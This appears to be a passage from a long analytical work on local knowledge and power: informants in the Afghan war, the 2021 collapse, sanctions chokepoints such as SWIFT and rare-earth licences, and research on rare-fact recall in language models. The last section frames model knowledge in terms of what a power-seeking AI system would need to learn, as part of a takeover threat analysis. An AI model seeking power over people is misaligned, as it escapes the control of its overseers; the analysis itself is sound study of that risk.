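Many former supporters of the Taliban were ready to come to terms. In *How to Create an Afghan Blackwater*, the journalist Anand Gopal describes hundreds of farmers meeting in an old petrol station near Kandahar in early December to decide what to do. Some men went straight to the Americans, including Hajji Bashar, whose story appears in an extract from Gopal's work published by the American Empire Project. He had been meeting American officials secretly since November, and in January he spent several days at one of their bases telling officers everything he knew about the Taliban. He handed over 15 truckloads of weapons and helped persuade the Taliban's former foreign minister to surrender. He was also a drug trafficker with a lot to gain from American goodwill, though that did not make his information false. A New York court later sentenced him to life in prison.

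On 9 January 2002, an American headquarters ordered special forces to raid two suspected al-Qaeda compounds in Uruzgan, a mountainous province north of Kandahar. According to ARSOF History, a US Army historical publication, the targets came from the intelligence staff of Central Command, which ran the war from Florida. Two weeks later, soldiers stormed a school and a military compound about a mile away. They killed 21 Afghans and took 27 prisoners, according to TIME's *How The U.S. Killed The Wrong Soldiers*. One American was slightly wounded. The US military said the dead were Taliban.

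Ware (2002), in *How the U.S. Killed the Wrong Afghans*, reported from the village that a government commission had in fact been using the school to collect weapons from the Taliban and expected three senior Taliban commanders to surrender soon. Gopal later investigated the raid for his book *No Good Men Among the Living*. Marginal Revolution's *No Good Men Among the Living* (2015) reproduces a summary of his findings by the writer and former diplomat Rory Stewart. The American soldiers had attacked the offices of two district governors, both opponents of the Taliban, and in half an hour had destroyed both of the groups that might have governed the district of Khas Uruzgan in opposition to the Taliban. The Americans tortured their prisoners, 26 by Gopal's count, and released them weeks later with apologies.

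According to Gopal, an Afghan ally had falsely named his rivals as Taliban, as happened in hundreds of other cases. Villagers told TIME within weeks that they suspected something similar. TIME also raised the possibility that the troops had gone to the wrong place. It noted that Mohammed Younis, the warlord who ran the military compound, was friendly with senior Taliban leaders, so the Americans had some grounds for suspicion whether or not anyone lied to them.

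More surveillance might not have prevented the mistake, because a Taliban arms depot and a government office that collects Taliban arms both look like a guarded building where men bring weapons. The soldiers did find a large cache, as Garamone reported for the Pentagon's news service in *Situation Unclear About U.S. Raid on Afghan Compound* (2002). The governor who had sent the commission could have explained why the weapons were there. But telling an Afghan official about a planned raid might also have warned the target, so the Americans had a reason not to consult him, even though that check would have helped them most.

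Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, seems to have exploited American ignorance for years. Speaking of people Sherzai wanted to get rid of, the British general Nick Carter told interviewers, "He claimed they were all Taliban, and we believed him." Carter thought the resulting attacks had driven people into the insurgency. SIGAR also found that the Taliban recovered partly because communities that American-backed strongmen had preyed on began to support them. A man falsely accused by an informant in 2002 might therefore have had good reason to join the Taliban by 2006.

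As the insurgency grew, the Americans depended on such men even more. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, was widely accused of torture and murder. American officials knew of the accusations, but he kept order in his area, and they continued to fund and train his police until the Taliban assassinated him in 2018. The New York Times reported that the CIA was paying Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to President Hamid Karzai in Kabul. Investigators had recorded Salehi soliciting a bribe, but Karzai had him released within hours of his arrest in 2010. The United States could have stopped paying either man, but it had made itself dependent on what they supplied.

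### Money for prisoners

The United States also placed advertisements in Afghanistan and Pakistan promising large sums to anyone who handed over enemy fighters, according to HuffPost. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir that his country had earned millions of dollars in bounties for prisoners it gave to the Americans.

Some of these prisoners went to Guantánamo Bay, the American military prison in Cuba. *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues, 2006) analysed 517 government summaries of evidence, prepared for hearings on whether to keep holding the detainees. It reports that American forces had captured only 5% of them. Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, the main coalition of anti-Taliban militias, had arrested 86% and turned them over while the bounties were on offer. These percentages seem to exclude the many detainees whose captors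 the summaries did not identify. By the government's account, 55% had committed no hostile act against the United States or its allies, and only 8% were fighters for al-Qaeda, the Taliban or another group.

Two lawyers for detainees helped write the report, though its data came from government documents. The figures show who made most of the arrests, but not how many captors received a reward or how many prisoners were innocent. A later study by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, examined the allegations against the men still detained. If all the allegations were true, 169 of the men had taken military or terrorist training in Afghanistan and 84 had fought for the Taliban. But some of the allegations presumably came from the same captors and informants, so they are weak evidence that the arrests were sound.

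Rewards are especially risky when there are few real enemies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district of 1,000 men contains 20 active Taliban, that informants name half of them, and that 3% of the other 980 men have a personal enemy willing to accuse them falsely. The Americans would then hear about 10 Taliban and 29 innocent men, so only about a quarter of the accusations would be true. If the district had 200 Taliban, the same rates would produce 100 true accusations and 24 false ones, so about four-fifths would be true. In early 2002, most of the Taliban had gone home or fled to Pakistan, so the accusations the Americans were paying for then were the least likely to be true.

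Taking only names that several people supply would help, provided that those people do not belong to one faction repeating one story.

### Why people denounce their neighbours

False accusations are common in civil wars. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gives the best-known account of them in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). An army that wants to punish only the people who help its enemy has to know who they are, and usually only their neighbours can tell it. A neighbour may denounce a man because he really is a rebel, or may use the army's violence against him over a disputed field, a broken engagement or a business debt.

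In Kalyvas's theory, people also weigh the risk of revenge. They inform when the army controls the area well enough to protect them, and keep quiet when the other side might return at night. The theory therefore predicts that selective killing, in which an army picks out particular people for what they have supposedly done, is most common where one side is dominant but the other can still reach people. A side in full control has few enemies left to denounce, and where the two sides are equally strong, both want names but nobody dares to inform. Kalyvas tested this prediction against the killings in villages of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the civil conflict of 1943–44, and the pattern largely fitted.

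The theory explains why more troops alone did not solve the Americans' problem. Protection encourages truthful informants, but it also makes malicious accusations safer, because the victim's relatives cannot easily take revenge. Kalyvas points out that armies can discourage lies by checking accusations and punishing people who make false ones. American units found this hard because they often could not tell which accusations were false, and the accuser might be the local official they relied on.

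The best statistical evidence on what makes people inform comes from Iraq. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2021) uses declassified counts of the tips that Iraqis gave to the American-led coalition. Tips fell after coalition or Iraqi government forces killed civilians by accident and rose after insurgents killed them. Fear alone should have reduced tips in both cases, so Iraqis seem to have been responding to who had done the killing.

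The measured effect was small. *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties* (2017), a Foreign Affairs article about the research, describes an increase of about one tip. Even one tip can matter if it reveals a roadside bomb. But a count of tips doesn't show whether they were true, so the study is more useful for learning how to get people to talk than how to get truthful information from them.

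In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found that Afghans gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that changes how much harm civilians suffer but should affect informing only through that harm. This makes it less likely that something else, such as a new army offensive, caused both the harm and the tips.

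### A source the CIA trusted

Unlike the informants in Kandahar and Uruzgan, who had mostly wanted to use American power, Humam al-Balawi wanted to kill the people who employed him. He was a Jordanian doctor who had written for jihadist websites until Jordan's intelligence service arrested him in early 2009. The Jordanians believed they had persuaded him to change sides, and sent him to Pakistan's border region to find al-Qaeda's leaders.

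He seemed to do this very well. He sent back a video of himself with a senior member of al-Qaeda, and later reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, its second-in-command. CIA officers invited him to meet them on 30 December 2009 at their base near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Guards let his car through the gates without searching him, partly to hide his identity and to avoid offending him. He then detonated a suicide vest, killing seven Americans who worked for the CIA, his Jordanian handler and the Afghan driver.

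The CIA had examined what al-Balawi sent rather than trusting him entirely. The video was real because al-Qaeda had helped him make it. Checking an informant's earlier reports works well against someone who is guessing or inventing, but an enemy organisation can give away some true information to make one lie believable. Leon Panetta, the agency's director, said in 2010 that a Jordanian officer had expressed doubts about al-Balawi some weeks before the bombing. The CIA officer who heard them did not pass them on.

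### Two attempts at repair

Within days of the bombing, Major General Michael Flynn, the senior American military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, published an unusually harsh criticism of his own profession. He wrote *Fixing Intel* (2010) with Matt Pottinger, a Marine captain, and Paul Batchelor of the Defense Intelligence Agency. They wrote that after eight years of war, American analysts were "ignorant of local economics and landowners" and only vaguely aware of who held power in a district. Analysts had spent too much of their effort on the networks that planted bombs and too little on the people those networks operated among.

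According to the report, the army already had much of the missing knowledge. Patrols, aid workers and officers who drank tea with elders learned a lot about their districts, but their notes stayed in local headquarters. Analysts in Kabul and Washington had so little information that some compared their work to fortune-telling. Flynn and his co-authors wanted analysts to travel between units as journalists do, collect what others had learned, and write it up district by district for anyone who needed it.

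That would have made better use of what soldiers knew, but soldiers left after a few months or a year, while the Taliban and the men who denounced people as Taliban stayed. SIGAR later found that frequent rotations had also damaged the advisory mission to the Afghan forces, because new advisers often arrived without a proper handover. A new officer could learn from a written report which elder mattered, but the elder had no reason to trust him yet.

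The army's other remedy was to hire academics. The Human Terrain System, which sent its first team to Khost in early 2007, attached small groups that included social scientists to combat brigades. The New York Times reported that year on an anthropologist who noticed that one village had many widows. She thought their sons, under pressure to support them, might join the insurgents for pay, so officers started a training programme for the widows. A patrol looking for bombs would probably have missed this problem. The colonel in command credited the team with helping to reduce his unit's combat operations by 60%, but other changes in the area may have contributed.

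The programme expanded quickly and had trouble finding qualified people. Many recruits knew neither the country nor its languages, so they worked through interpreters whose translations they could not check. The executive board of the American Anthropological Association opposed the programme in October 2007. It warned that villagers could hardly refuse to talk to someone who arrived with armed soldiers, and that commanders might use what they said to choose targets. Three of the social scientists died, two in Afghanistan and one in Iraq. Army investigators found problems with time sheets and allegations of sexual harassment. The army ended the programme in 2014, after spending more than $700 million on it.

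The anthropologists' objection was ethical, but it also had practical consequences. If villagers believed an interview might lead to a raid, they had the same reasons to lie to a social scientist as to an intelligence officer.

### The Taliban's deals

The Taliban had less money and far worse equipment, but they started with many of the relationships the Americans were trying to learn about. The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Taliban won* explains that most Taliban came from rural villages and belonged to the same clans as local officials and commanders. They had also set up shadow governments in every province.

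In February 2020, after talks that excluded the Afghan government, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. Around the same time, the Taliban began making deals with low-ranking officials in the villages. Afghan officials often described these deals as ceasefires, but officials quoted by the Press Herald said the Taliban were offering money for government weapons. The deals later spread to districts and then to provincial capitals.

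The Taliban usually surrounded an outpost, cut its supply road and opened negotiations. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes Taliban committees that telephoned commanders and offered to spare their men. They also pressured soldiers' families and sent elders to negotiate, many of them Taliban supporters picked for the job. One district police chief in Wardak, near Kabul, received more than ten calls before surrendering his headquarters in May 2021. In Laghman, east of the capital, elders negotiated with the commanders of seven outposts for ten days, and at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons for safe passage. At least 26 outposts and bases in four provinces had surrendered this way since the start of May, according to The Irish Times' *Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender*.

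Many of these arguments worked because they were true. The elders told soldiers that no reinforcements were coming, and usually none were. The Taliban mixed in lies, such as claims that the Americans had secretly promised them particular districts. An isolated commander could not check these claims, because the real agreement was partly secret and his own government told him very little.

Each surrender made the next more likely. A former Afghan official said that police who had gone unpaid for months left their posts, and that nearby soldiers assumed the police had made a deal and ran too. As in Singh's account of coups, every commander tried to guess what the others would do. The Taliban took 33 of the country's 34 provinces within ten days of 6 August. On 15 August President Ashraf Ghani fled by helicopter and Taliban fighters entered his palace. John Sopko, then head of SIGAR, concluded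 that the Taliban "did not capture most districts and provinces through military victory", the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

### Other explanations for the collapse

The Taliban had had local ties for years, so those ties alone cannot explain the timing. In 2015 they captured Kunduz, a provincial capital in the north, but government forces retook it with American help. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, then far fewer after the agreement. The reduction allowed the Taliban to gather large forces around isolated bases for the first time in years. The Afghan air force could not make up the difference, because it lost three-quarters of its American-contracted maintenance workers between April and June 2021. SIGAR ranks the decision to withdraw first among the causes, because Afghan soldiers had relied on the Americans to prevent heavy losses and to make the Afghan government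 pay them.

Not every unit negotiated. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, stresses that government forces fought fiercely in many areas. A resident of Badghis, in the north-west, told researchers that the Taliban there knew every route, while the soldiers came from other provinces. But he thought the army lost mainly because the government had failed to support it.

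Still, foreign withdrawal does not always bring a government down so fast. President Najibullah's government lasted three years after Soviet troops left in 1989, though it kept receiving Soviet money and weapons for most of that time. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield told SIGAR that Najibullah was a much better leader than Ghani, who distrusted regional strongmen and often replaced commanders. When the police commander of Uruzgan died in 2015, tribal elders asked Ghani to appoint his brother. Ghani refused, and over the following months nearly 200 security posts fell to the Taliban as police changed sides. Ghani made this mistake even though he was an Afghan with plenty of advisers and the elders had told him whom they wanted.

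The American withdrawal probably made surrender sensible for many commanders, while local connections let the Taliban arrange so many surrenders in a few months. An outsider with the same weapons but no relatives, elders or shadow officials to call on would probably have had to fight for more districts.

Corruption had weakened the army as well. President Biden said in July 2021 that the government had 300,000 soldiers and police. Khalid Payenda, finance minister until that August, later put the real number at 40,000 to 50,000 at best and said the rest were "ghosts", invented men whose salaries went to officers. Payenda had reasons to blame the security ministries, and his estimate may be too low. But on 14 August, when the Taliban already held most of the country, the American-funded payroll system listed 112,924 police and recorded 93.5% of them as present for duty.

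## Financial and industrial chokepoints: dollar payments, SWIFT and rare earths

Most large payments between countries pass through a few organisations that keep records of them. The United States can therefore see much of the money that companies in Hong Kong send to companies in Dubai, although it never found out how many of the Afghan policemen on its payroll existed. Like Baghdad and Caracas, these organisations are chokepoints, but a government that controls one can hurt people thousands of miles away without sending troops. It can also look up obscure companies that it would never have known to ask about.

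### How a dollar payment travels

Suppose an importer in Turkey owes $200,000 to a timber company in Brazil.

1. The importer tells its Turkish bank to pay. The Turkish bank keeps its own dollars at a bank in New York, in what bankers call a correspondent account.
2. The Turkish bank sends the New York bank an instruction through SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. The message names the payer, the payee and the amount.
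3. The New York bank takes $200,000 out of the Turkish bank's account and transfers it to the American bank that holds the Brazilian bank's dollars. This step is called clearing.
4. The second American bank adds the money to the Brazilian bank's account and confirms this in another SWIFT message. The Brazilian bank then pays the timber company.

SWIFT carries only the payment messages. The dollars move between accounts at banks in the United States, even if neither the company paying nor the company being paid does any business there. A government can therefore stop the payment either at SWIFT, which is based near Brussels, or at the American banks, which have to obey US law.

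### Blocking and watching

Farrell and Newman, two political scientists, trace SWIFT's history in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. Each bank that joined made the network more useful to the others, and by 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. Farrell and Newman argue that many global networks grow this way. Businesses create a hub for efficiency, and then no member can easily leave unless the others do too.

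A government can use such a hub to shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or to learn from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. The second name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. In their theory, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub, meaning legal or physical control, and institutions able to use that control. The United States has jurisdiction over much of the internet's traffic and has agencies that can read it. But it had no domestic institutions for ordering internet companies to cut other countries off, so it could use only the panopticon effect there.

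SWIFT at first resisted being used for surveillance. In 1992 it refused a request for data from an international body that fights money laundering, arguing that it was more like a telephone company than a bank. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for its records. Because SWIFT kept a copy of them at a data centre in Virginia, it found it hard to refuse, and it secretly supplied the data for several years.

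These payment records are long-tail knowledge that the watcher did not have to ask anyone for. They are more reliable than an Afghan informant in one respect, because a payer who names the wrong account loses his money. But they show only which accounts the money moved between, and a company can give its bank a true name and address and still hide who owns it.

### Iran, 2012 and 2018

Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran to pay for its nuclear programme, and the following month a Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government punish SWIFT. In March the European Union banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. American and European officials needed little more than a list of banks to get them cut off.

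Iran's oil exports fell by roughly 40% that year, but the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil in July, so we can't tell how much of the fall the SWIFT ban caused. Iran's foreign minister made lifting the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and Farrell and Newman describe its removal as a key part of the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme.

President Trump left that agreement in 2018 and threatened to bring back the SWIFT restrictions. European governments opposed him this time, but SWIFT, although a Belgian organisation, disconnected major Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had thought Washington might struggle to act alone against united European opposition, but in this case a threat was enough.

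### Russia from 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT in March and three more in June. Many Western banks also announced they were leaving Russia, although their governments had generally not told them to. They included Citibank, which had handled more of Russia's import transactions in 2016 than any other bank.

In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei use Russian customs records to estimate the effects. The records show the banks each firm used in 2016 and 2017. Jiao and Wei compare firms that used the affected banks with firms that used other banks and traded the same product with the same country in the same month.

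| Measure | Change in imports from Western countries | Change in imports from other countries |
|---|---|---|
| First round of SWIFT bans | −24% | −8% |
| Second round of SWIFT bans | −37% | +6% |
| Departure of Western banks | −49% | −27% |

These figures measure how far customers of the affected banks fell behind other importers. Those other importers may have picked up some of the lost business, so Russia's total imports may have fallen by less. Even so, the two columns differ sharply. Russian firms could keep buying from China partly because they could pay in renminbi, and Jiao and Wei find that payment in non-Western currencies weakened the sanctions.

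The bans also did not cover many banks, including Gazprombank, through which European customers paid for Russian gas. *The Evolution of the US Russia Sanctions Regime*, published by the Free Russia Foundation, which campaigns against the Russian government, counts 200 smaller Russian banks that stayed on SWIFT.

### Small firms and old tankers

After a government shuts out a country's main banks, it has to deal with the firms that trade for that country under other names. FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, describes these firms in unusual detail in *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025). In the reports for 2024, it found about $9 billion in payments with possible links to Iran. Much of that money had passed through correspondent accounts at American banks, which means Iran was evading the dollar sanctions partly by using dollars.

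Most Iranian oil exports go to small independent refineries in China. Oil buyers, mainly in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, paid trading companies in the Emirates and shell companies in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong companies sent billions of dollars to other shell companies, most of them in Dubai. Some of the money then went to shipping companies, or to firms that may have been buying restricted technology for Iran.

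To find these companies, the analysts needed the small local facts that proponents of local knowledge have in mind. They looked for firms that had registered recently, had little or no online presence, made large payments for no clear purpose, or shared an address or trading partners with companies already under sanctions. An honest new business might show several of these signs, and Mondaq's *FinCEN Alert AML Compliance Implications of IRGC Sanctions Evasion and Illicit Finance* explains that no single sign is decisive. FinCEN therefore dropped any payment whose link to Iran it could not corroborate from its own records or public sources. This left 2,027 payments of at least $500,000 each, and 166 companies accounted for 95% of the activity.

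That list is much shorter than the one needed to govern a province, but it goes out of date quickly. FinCEN published its analysis in October 2025, long after the money had moved. In June 2025, the Treasury sanctioned dozens of front companies, including Magical Eagle and Golden Pen General Trading, that it said had helped to sell billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil since 2022. Their owners could register new companies in far less time than it took to sanction these. The $9 billion also leaves out smaller payments and anything that no bank found suspicious, so it is not an estimate of all Iran's hidden trade.

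Ships present a similar problem. According to the Free Russia Foundation, the fleet of tankers that Russia uses to avoid Western restrictions on its oil grew from fewer than 100 in 2022 to as many as 600 in 2025, of which Western governments had sanctioned 444. Many are old ships with obscure owners. To act against one, officials have to find out who controls it and where it loaded its cargo, even though its crew may have switched off the transponder that reports its position. Payment records can help here too. FinCEN found that shipping companies had sent about $93 million to law firms' accounts to buy oil tankers.

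### Making banks investigate their customers

Washington also used the threat of penalties to make foreign banks deal with the long tail. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the Treasury to punish foreign banks for transactions that helped Russia's arms industry. Such measures, which target third parties for dealing with a sanctioned country, are called secondary sanctions. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order covered conduct entirely outside the United States, including indirect links through a bank's customers.

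A bank could lose its American correspondent accounts, and with them its normal way of making dollar payments. The order covered banks that had helped "knowingly or unknowingly", so ignorance was no defence (Akin Gump, *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions*, 2024). The Treasury also published advice on how to spot risky customers, according to Locke Lord's *Warning Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024).

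A bank in Istanbul or Shenzhen can find out what a local trading firm does much more easily than an official in Washington can. It has the firm's account history, its staff speak the language, and it can refuse a payment until the firm produces an invoice. It can also trace a sale beyond its own customer. OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024) reports that in August 2024, banks in the Emirates rejected payments for Chinese electronics when the final buyer was Russian.

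But a frightened bank often doesn't need to investigate a customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer brings in $50,000 a year in fees and that losing its dollar accounts would cost the bank $500 million. The bank is better off turning the customer away if it thinks the chance of that loss is greater than 1 in 10,000. Few honest firms that trade with Russia could convince a bank that the risk is lower than that. OSW found that payment problems also affected goods that were not under sanctions, such as clothing, and hit small and medium-sized Russian companies hardest. Some Chinese banks treated all yuan that had passed through the Russian financial system as tainted.

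The banks gained by refusing innocent customers, but this mostly hurt Russian importers and their suppliers. Washington could therefore tolerate far more of these mistakes than it could in Afghanistan, where informants gained by accusing innocent men and the Americans eventually suffered for it.

The threat worked quickly. In February 2024, the Treasury had not yet used the order against any foreign bank, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, but its deputy secretary, Wally Adeyemo, was already crediting it with "putting sand in the gears". Turkey's exports to Russia fell by a third in the first quarter, according to Financial Times figures in Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*. Turkey's combined exports to Russia and its neighbours of goods with military uses fell by 40%, so firms had not simply rerouted them through Kazakhstan or Georgia.

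The effect on trade with China did not last. OSW reports that China's exports to Russia fell by more than 10% year on year in March and April 2024, but by August they were 10% higher than a year earlier. Small banks near the border, with few links to the global financial system, partly replaced the large ones that had withdrawn. Russian companies also set up subsidiaries in other countries or hired intermediaries with no formal connection to Russia. Russia's total imports in the first eight months of 2024 were about 8% lower than a year earlier, and goods became more expensive and took longer to arrive.

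Banks with no dollar business had little to fear, and trade that mattered to both the Russian and Chinese governments seems to have had some protection. The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024) cites banking sources who said that payments in "priority areas" were still going through smoothly. Washington also had reason not to carry out its threat against the largest Chinese banks. Deccan Herald's *Why Haven't Sanctions Stopped Russia?* explains that American companies might then have been unable to pay Chinese factories, which could have raised prices for American shoppers. These banks had largely complied anyway, but their role in paying for American imports also gave them leverage over Washington.

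### China's rare-earth licences

China controls an industrial chokepoint in rare earths, 17 metals used in products such as electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems, often as powerful magnets. China produces about 69% of the world's supply and has about 85% of the processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*.

In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. TRT World's *China streamlines rare earth export licences* reports that magnet exports slumped in April and May, and that some foreign carmakers had to shut parts of their production.

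Exporters had to get a licence for every shipment. Investing News Network's *China Issues First Streamlined Rare Earth Export Licenses* reports that companies in the European Union were involved in more than 2,000 applications, of which officials approved just over half. Applicants also have to declare who will finally use the material, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report*. Chinese officials can therefore learn which foreign factories depend on which metals. This is another example of the panopticon effect, with applicants supplying the information themselves.

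Applicants could lie on the forms, and an official in Beijing cannot easily inspect a factory in Ohio. China has nevertheless attached conditions to some licences. Sakshi Post's *Indian firms get licenses to import rare earth magnets from China* reports that three firms permitted to import magnets into India may not re-export them to the United States or use them for defence. The risk of losing future supply may deter firms from breaking these conditions, even if inspections are rare.

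Some Chinese manufacturers evaded the controls by putting their magnets into motors before exporting them, because a loose magnet needs a licence and a finished motor does not. Others began making magnets without the restricted metals. When some switched to holmium, another rare earth, the government added it to the list. Even within China, the ministry was learning about gaps in its rules from the firms that were using them.

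On 9 October 2025, China announced much broader rules. Companies anywhere in the world would have needed its permission to export products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material and had to submit their documents in Chinese, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed to a truce.

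China paused the October rules for a year. In exchange, the United States delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to foreign companies half-owned by firms on its blacklist, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains. Trump also cut a tariff on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%. China's hold over rare earths probably helped it get these concessions, but it also had to pause its own rules, and it was facing tariffs on its goods.

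The truce has held so far, but only through short extensions. In November 2026, China extended its pause on the October rules until 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce also expires. It then extended its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China still requires ordinary licences for these three metals and still bans exports for American military use. It also still requires licences for the original seven rare earths, under its April 2025 rule. The day after the second extension, Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China.

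China's government is using the same licences to bargain with Europe. Realtid's *Glädjebesked för EU* reports that it has said it will keep approving exports there even if its truce with the United States ends, but that it wants the European Union to support Chinese purchases of some goods with both civilian and military uses.

### What a hub can make others do

Controlling a hub is useful for cutting others off. American officials could stop a bank from using dollars without knowing anything about its branches, and Chinese officials could halt a car factory without knowing where it was. Neither cutoff was complete, because customers found other currencies, suppliers or designs. But they usually paid more or waited longer, and in a long conflict that may be enough for the government that controls the hub.

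Getting another government to change its policy is harder, and the successes involved concessions that outsiders could verify. The United States could delay an export rule with a single decision in Washington, which Chinese officials could easily confirm. Iran's nuclear concessions in 2015 were more demanding, but they concerned a limited number of sites that international inspectors could visit. Neither bargain required the government that controlled the chokepoint to know which provincial officials would obey.

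The same pressure failed when giving in would have threatened something the other government cared about more. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine three years after its banks first lost access to SWIFT. Iran did not accept a stricter agreement after the sanctions returned in 2018, and from 2019 it exceeded the uranium enrichment limits it had accepted in 2015.

Sanctions can also have unintended effects on how a country works. The US Treasury, in a statement FinCEN quotes, says Iranian whistleblowers have accused government agents of embezzling billions of dollars through the hidden banking network. Sanctions created the need for that network and so gave power to the people who could run it. Washington could make Iran's trade more secretive and expensive, but it had no comparable way to prevent corruption among Iranian officials.

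A newcomer could not have acquired this kind of power on demand. Anyone can read how SWIFT works, but the Treasury could issue its subpoenas only because American banks had become central to world trade over several decades and SWIFT kept records in Virginia. Using a hub as a weapon also gives its customers a reason to leave. From 1 January 2027, magnets in American weapons may no longer contain material that China has mined or processed, according to *Zeitdruck bei schweren Seltenen Erden* (2026). *Malaysia allows first export of raw rare earths under new rules* (The Straits Times) reports that Malaysia is trying to attract rare earth processors. Replacing China's refineries will probably take years, so for now many manufacturers have to tell Chinese officials who their customers are.

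## Rare facts in language models, and whether AI makes local knowledge transferable

The US Treasury can look up an obscure trading company because banks have to record the company's payments. A language model starts only with what people have chosen to write down, which leaves out much of the long tail of rare facts. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. The more of the long tail this knowledge covers, the less an AI system seeking power would have to search or ask.

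### An early result

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For a question about which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who were given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

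To see whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. They also estimated that a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well. But when they gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models did at least as well on rare facts as on common ones.

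The estimate now looks far too pessimistic. Later models have learned a great many rare facts, although they often cannot produce them when asked.

### Stored but not recalled

A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but cannot retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested for these two failures separately, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

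One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The passage helped the model a great deal, because it resembled what the model had probably read in training. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts at either task.

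The recall test consisted of four questions, asked without the passage. Two went in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). The model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning through intermediate steps. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without it, and only 5–20% of those the model had not stored, so it seems mainly to help models find an answer they already have. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

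Part of the gap arises because a model could pass the storage test on either of two tasks but had to pass all four recall questions. This matters less when comparing popular facts with rare ones, because both were tested the same way. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with popularity measured by visits to the Wikipedia page.

| | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth |
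|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model could state about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones without reasoning. If it had stored the rare facts as completely as the popular ones, it could still have stated only 63% of them, so nearly all of the difference came from recall.

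GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction, but 74% in reverse. When the question came with a list of possible answers, models generally did as well in reverse. An outsider who knows an office but not the name of the person who holds it might therefore do better by giving the model a shortlist of candidates.

These results support the acquisition view, but only for a narrow kind of fact. Even the least-visited pages in the sample were Wikipedia articles, which rarely record how much a district officer owes or which of his cousins he would refuse to arrest. Calderon and colleagues also left out facts that might change over time and questions to which a web search gave more than one answer. An official's loyalties can change within a week, and two informants may describe them differently.

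### Rival accounts

Facts about power are often disputed, as the dozen versions of the Cholula massacre show. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues tested whether models can report both sides of a disagreement about a rare fact. They looked for contradictions between web pages that standard quality filters remove from training data. One page, for example, gave Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gave it as 27 August. They kept 1,094 questions for which independent sources supported both answers.

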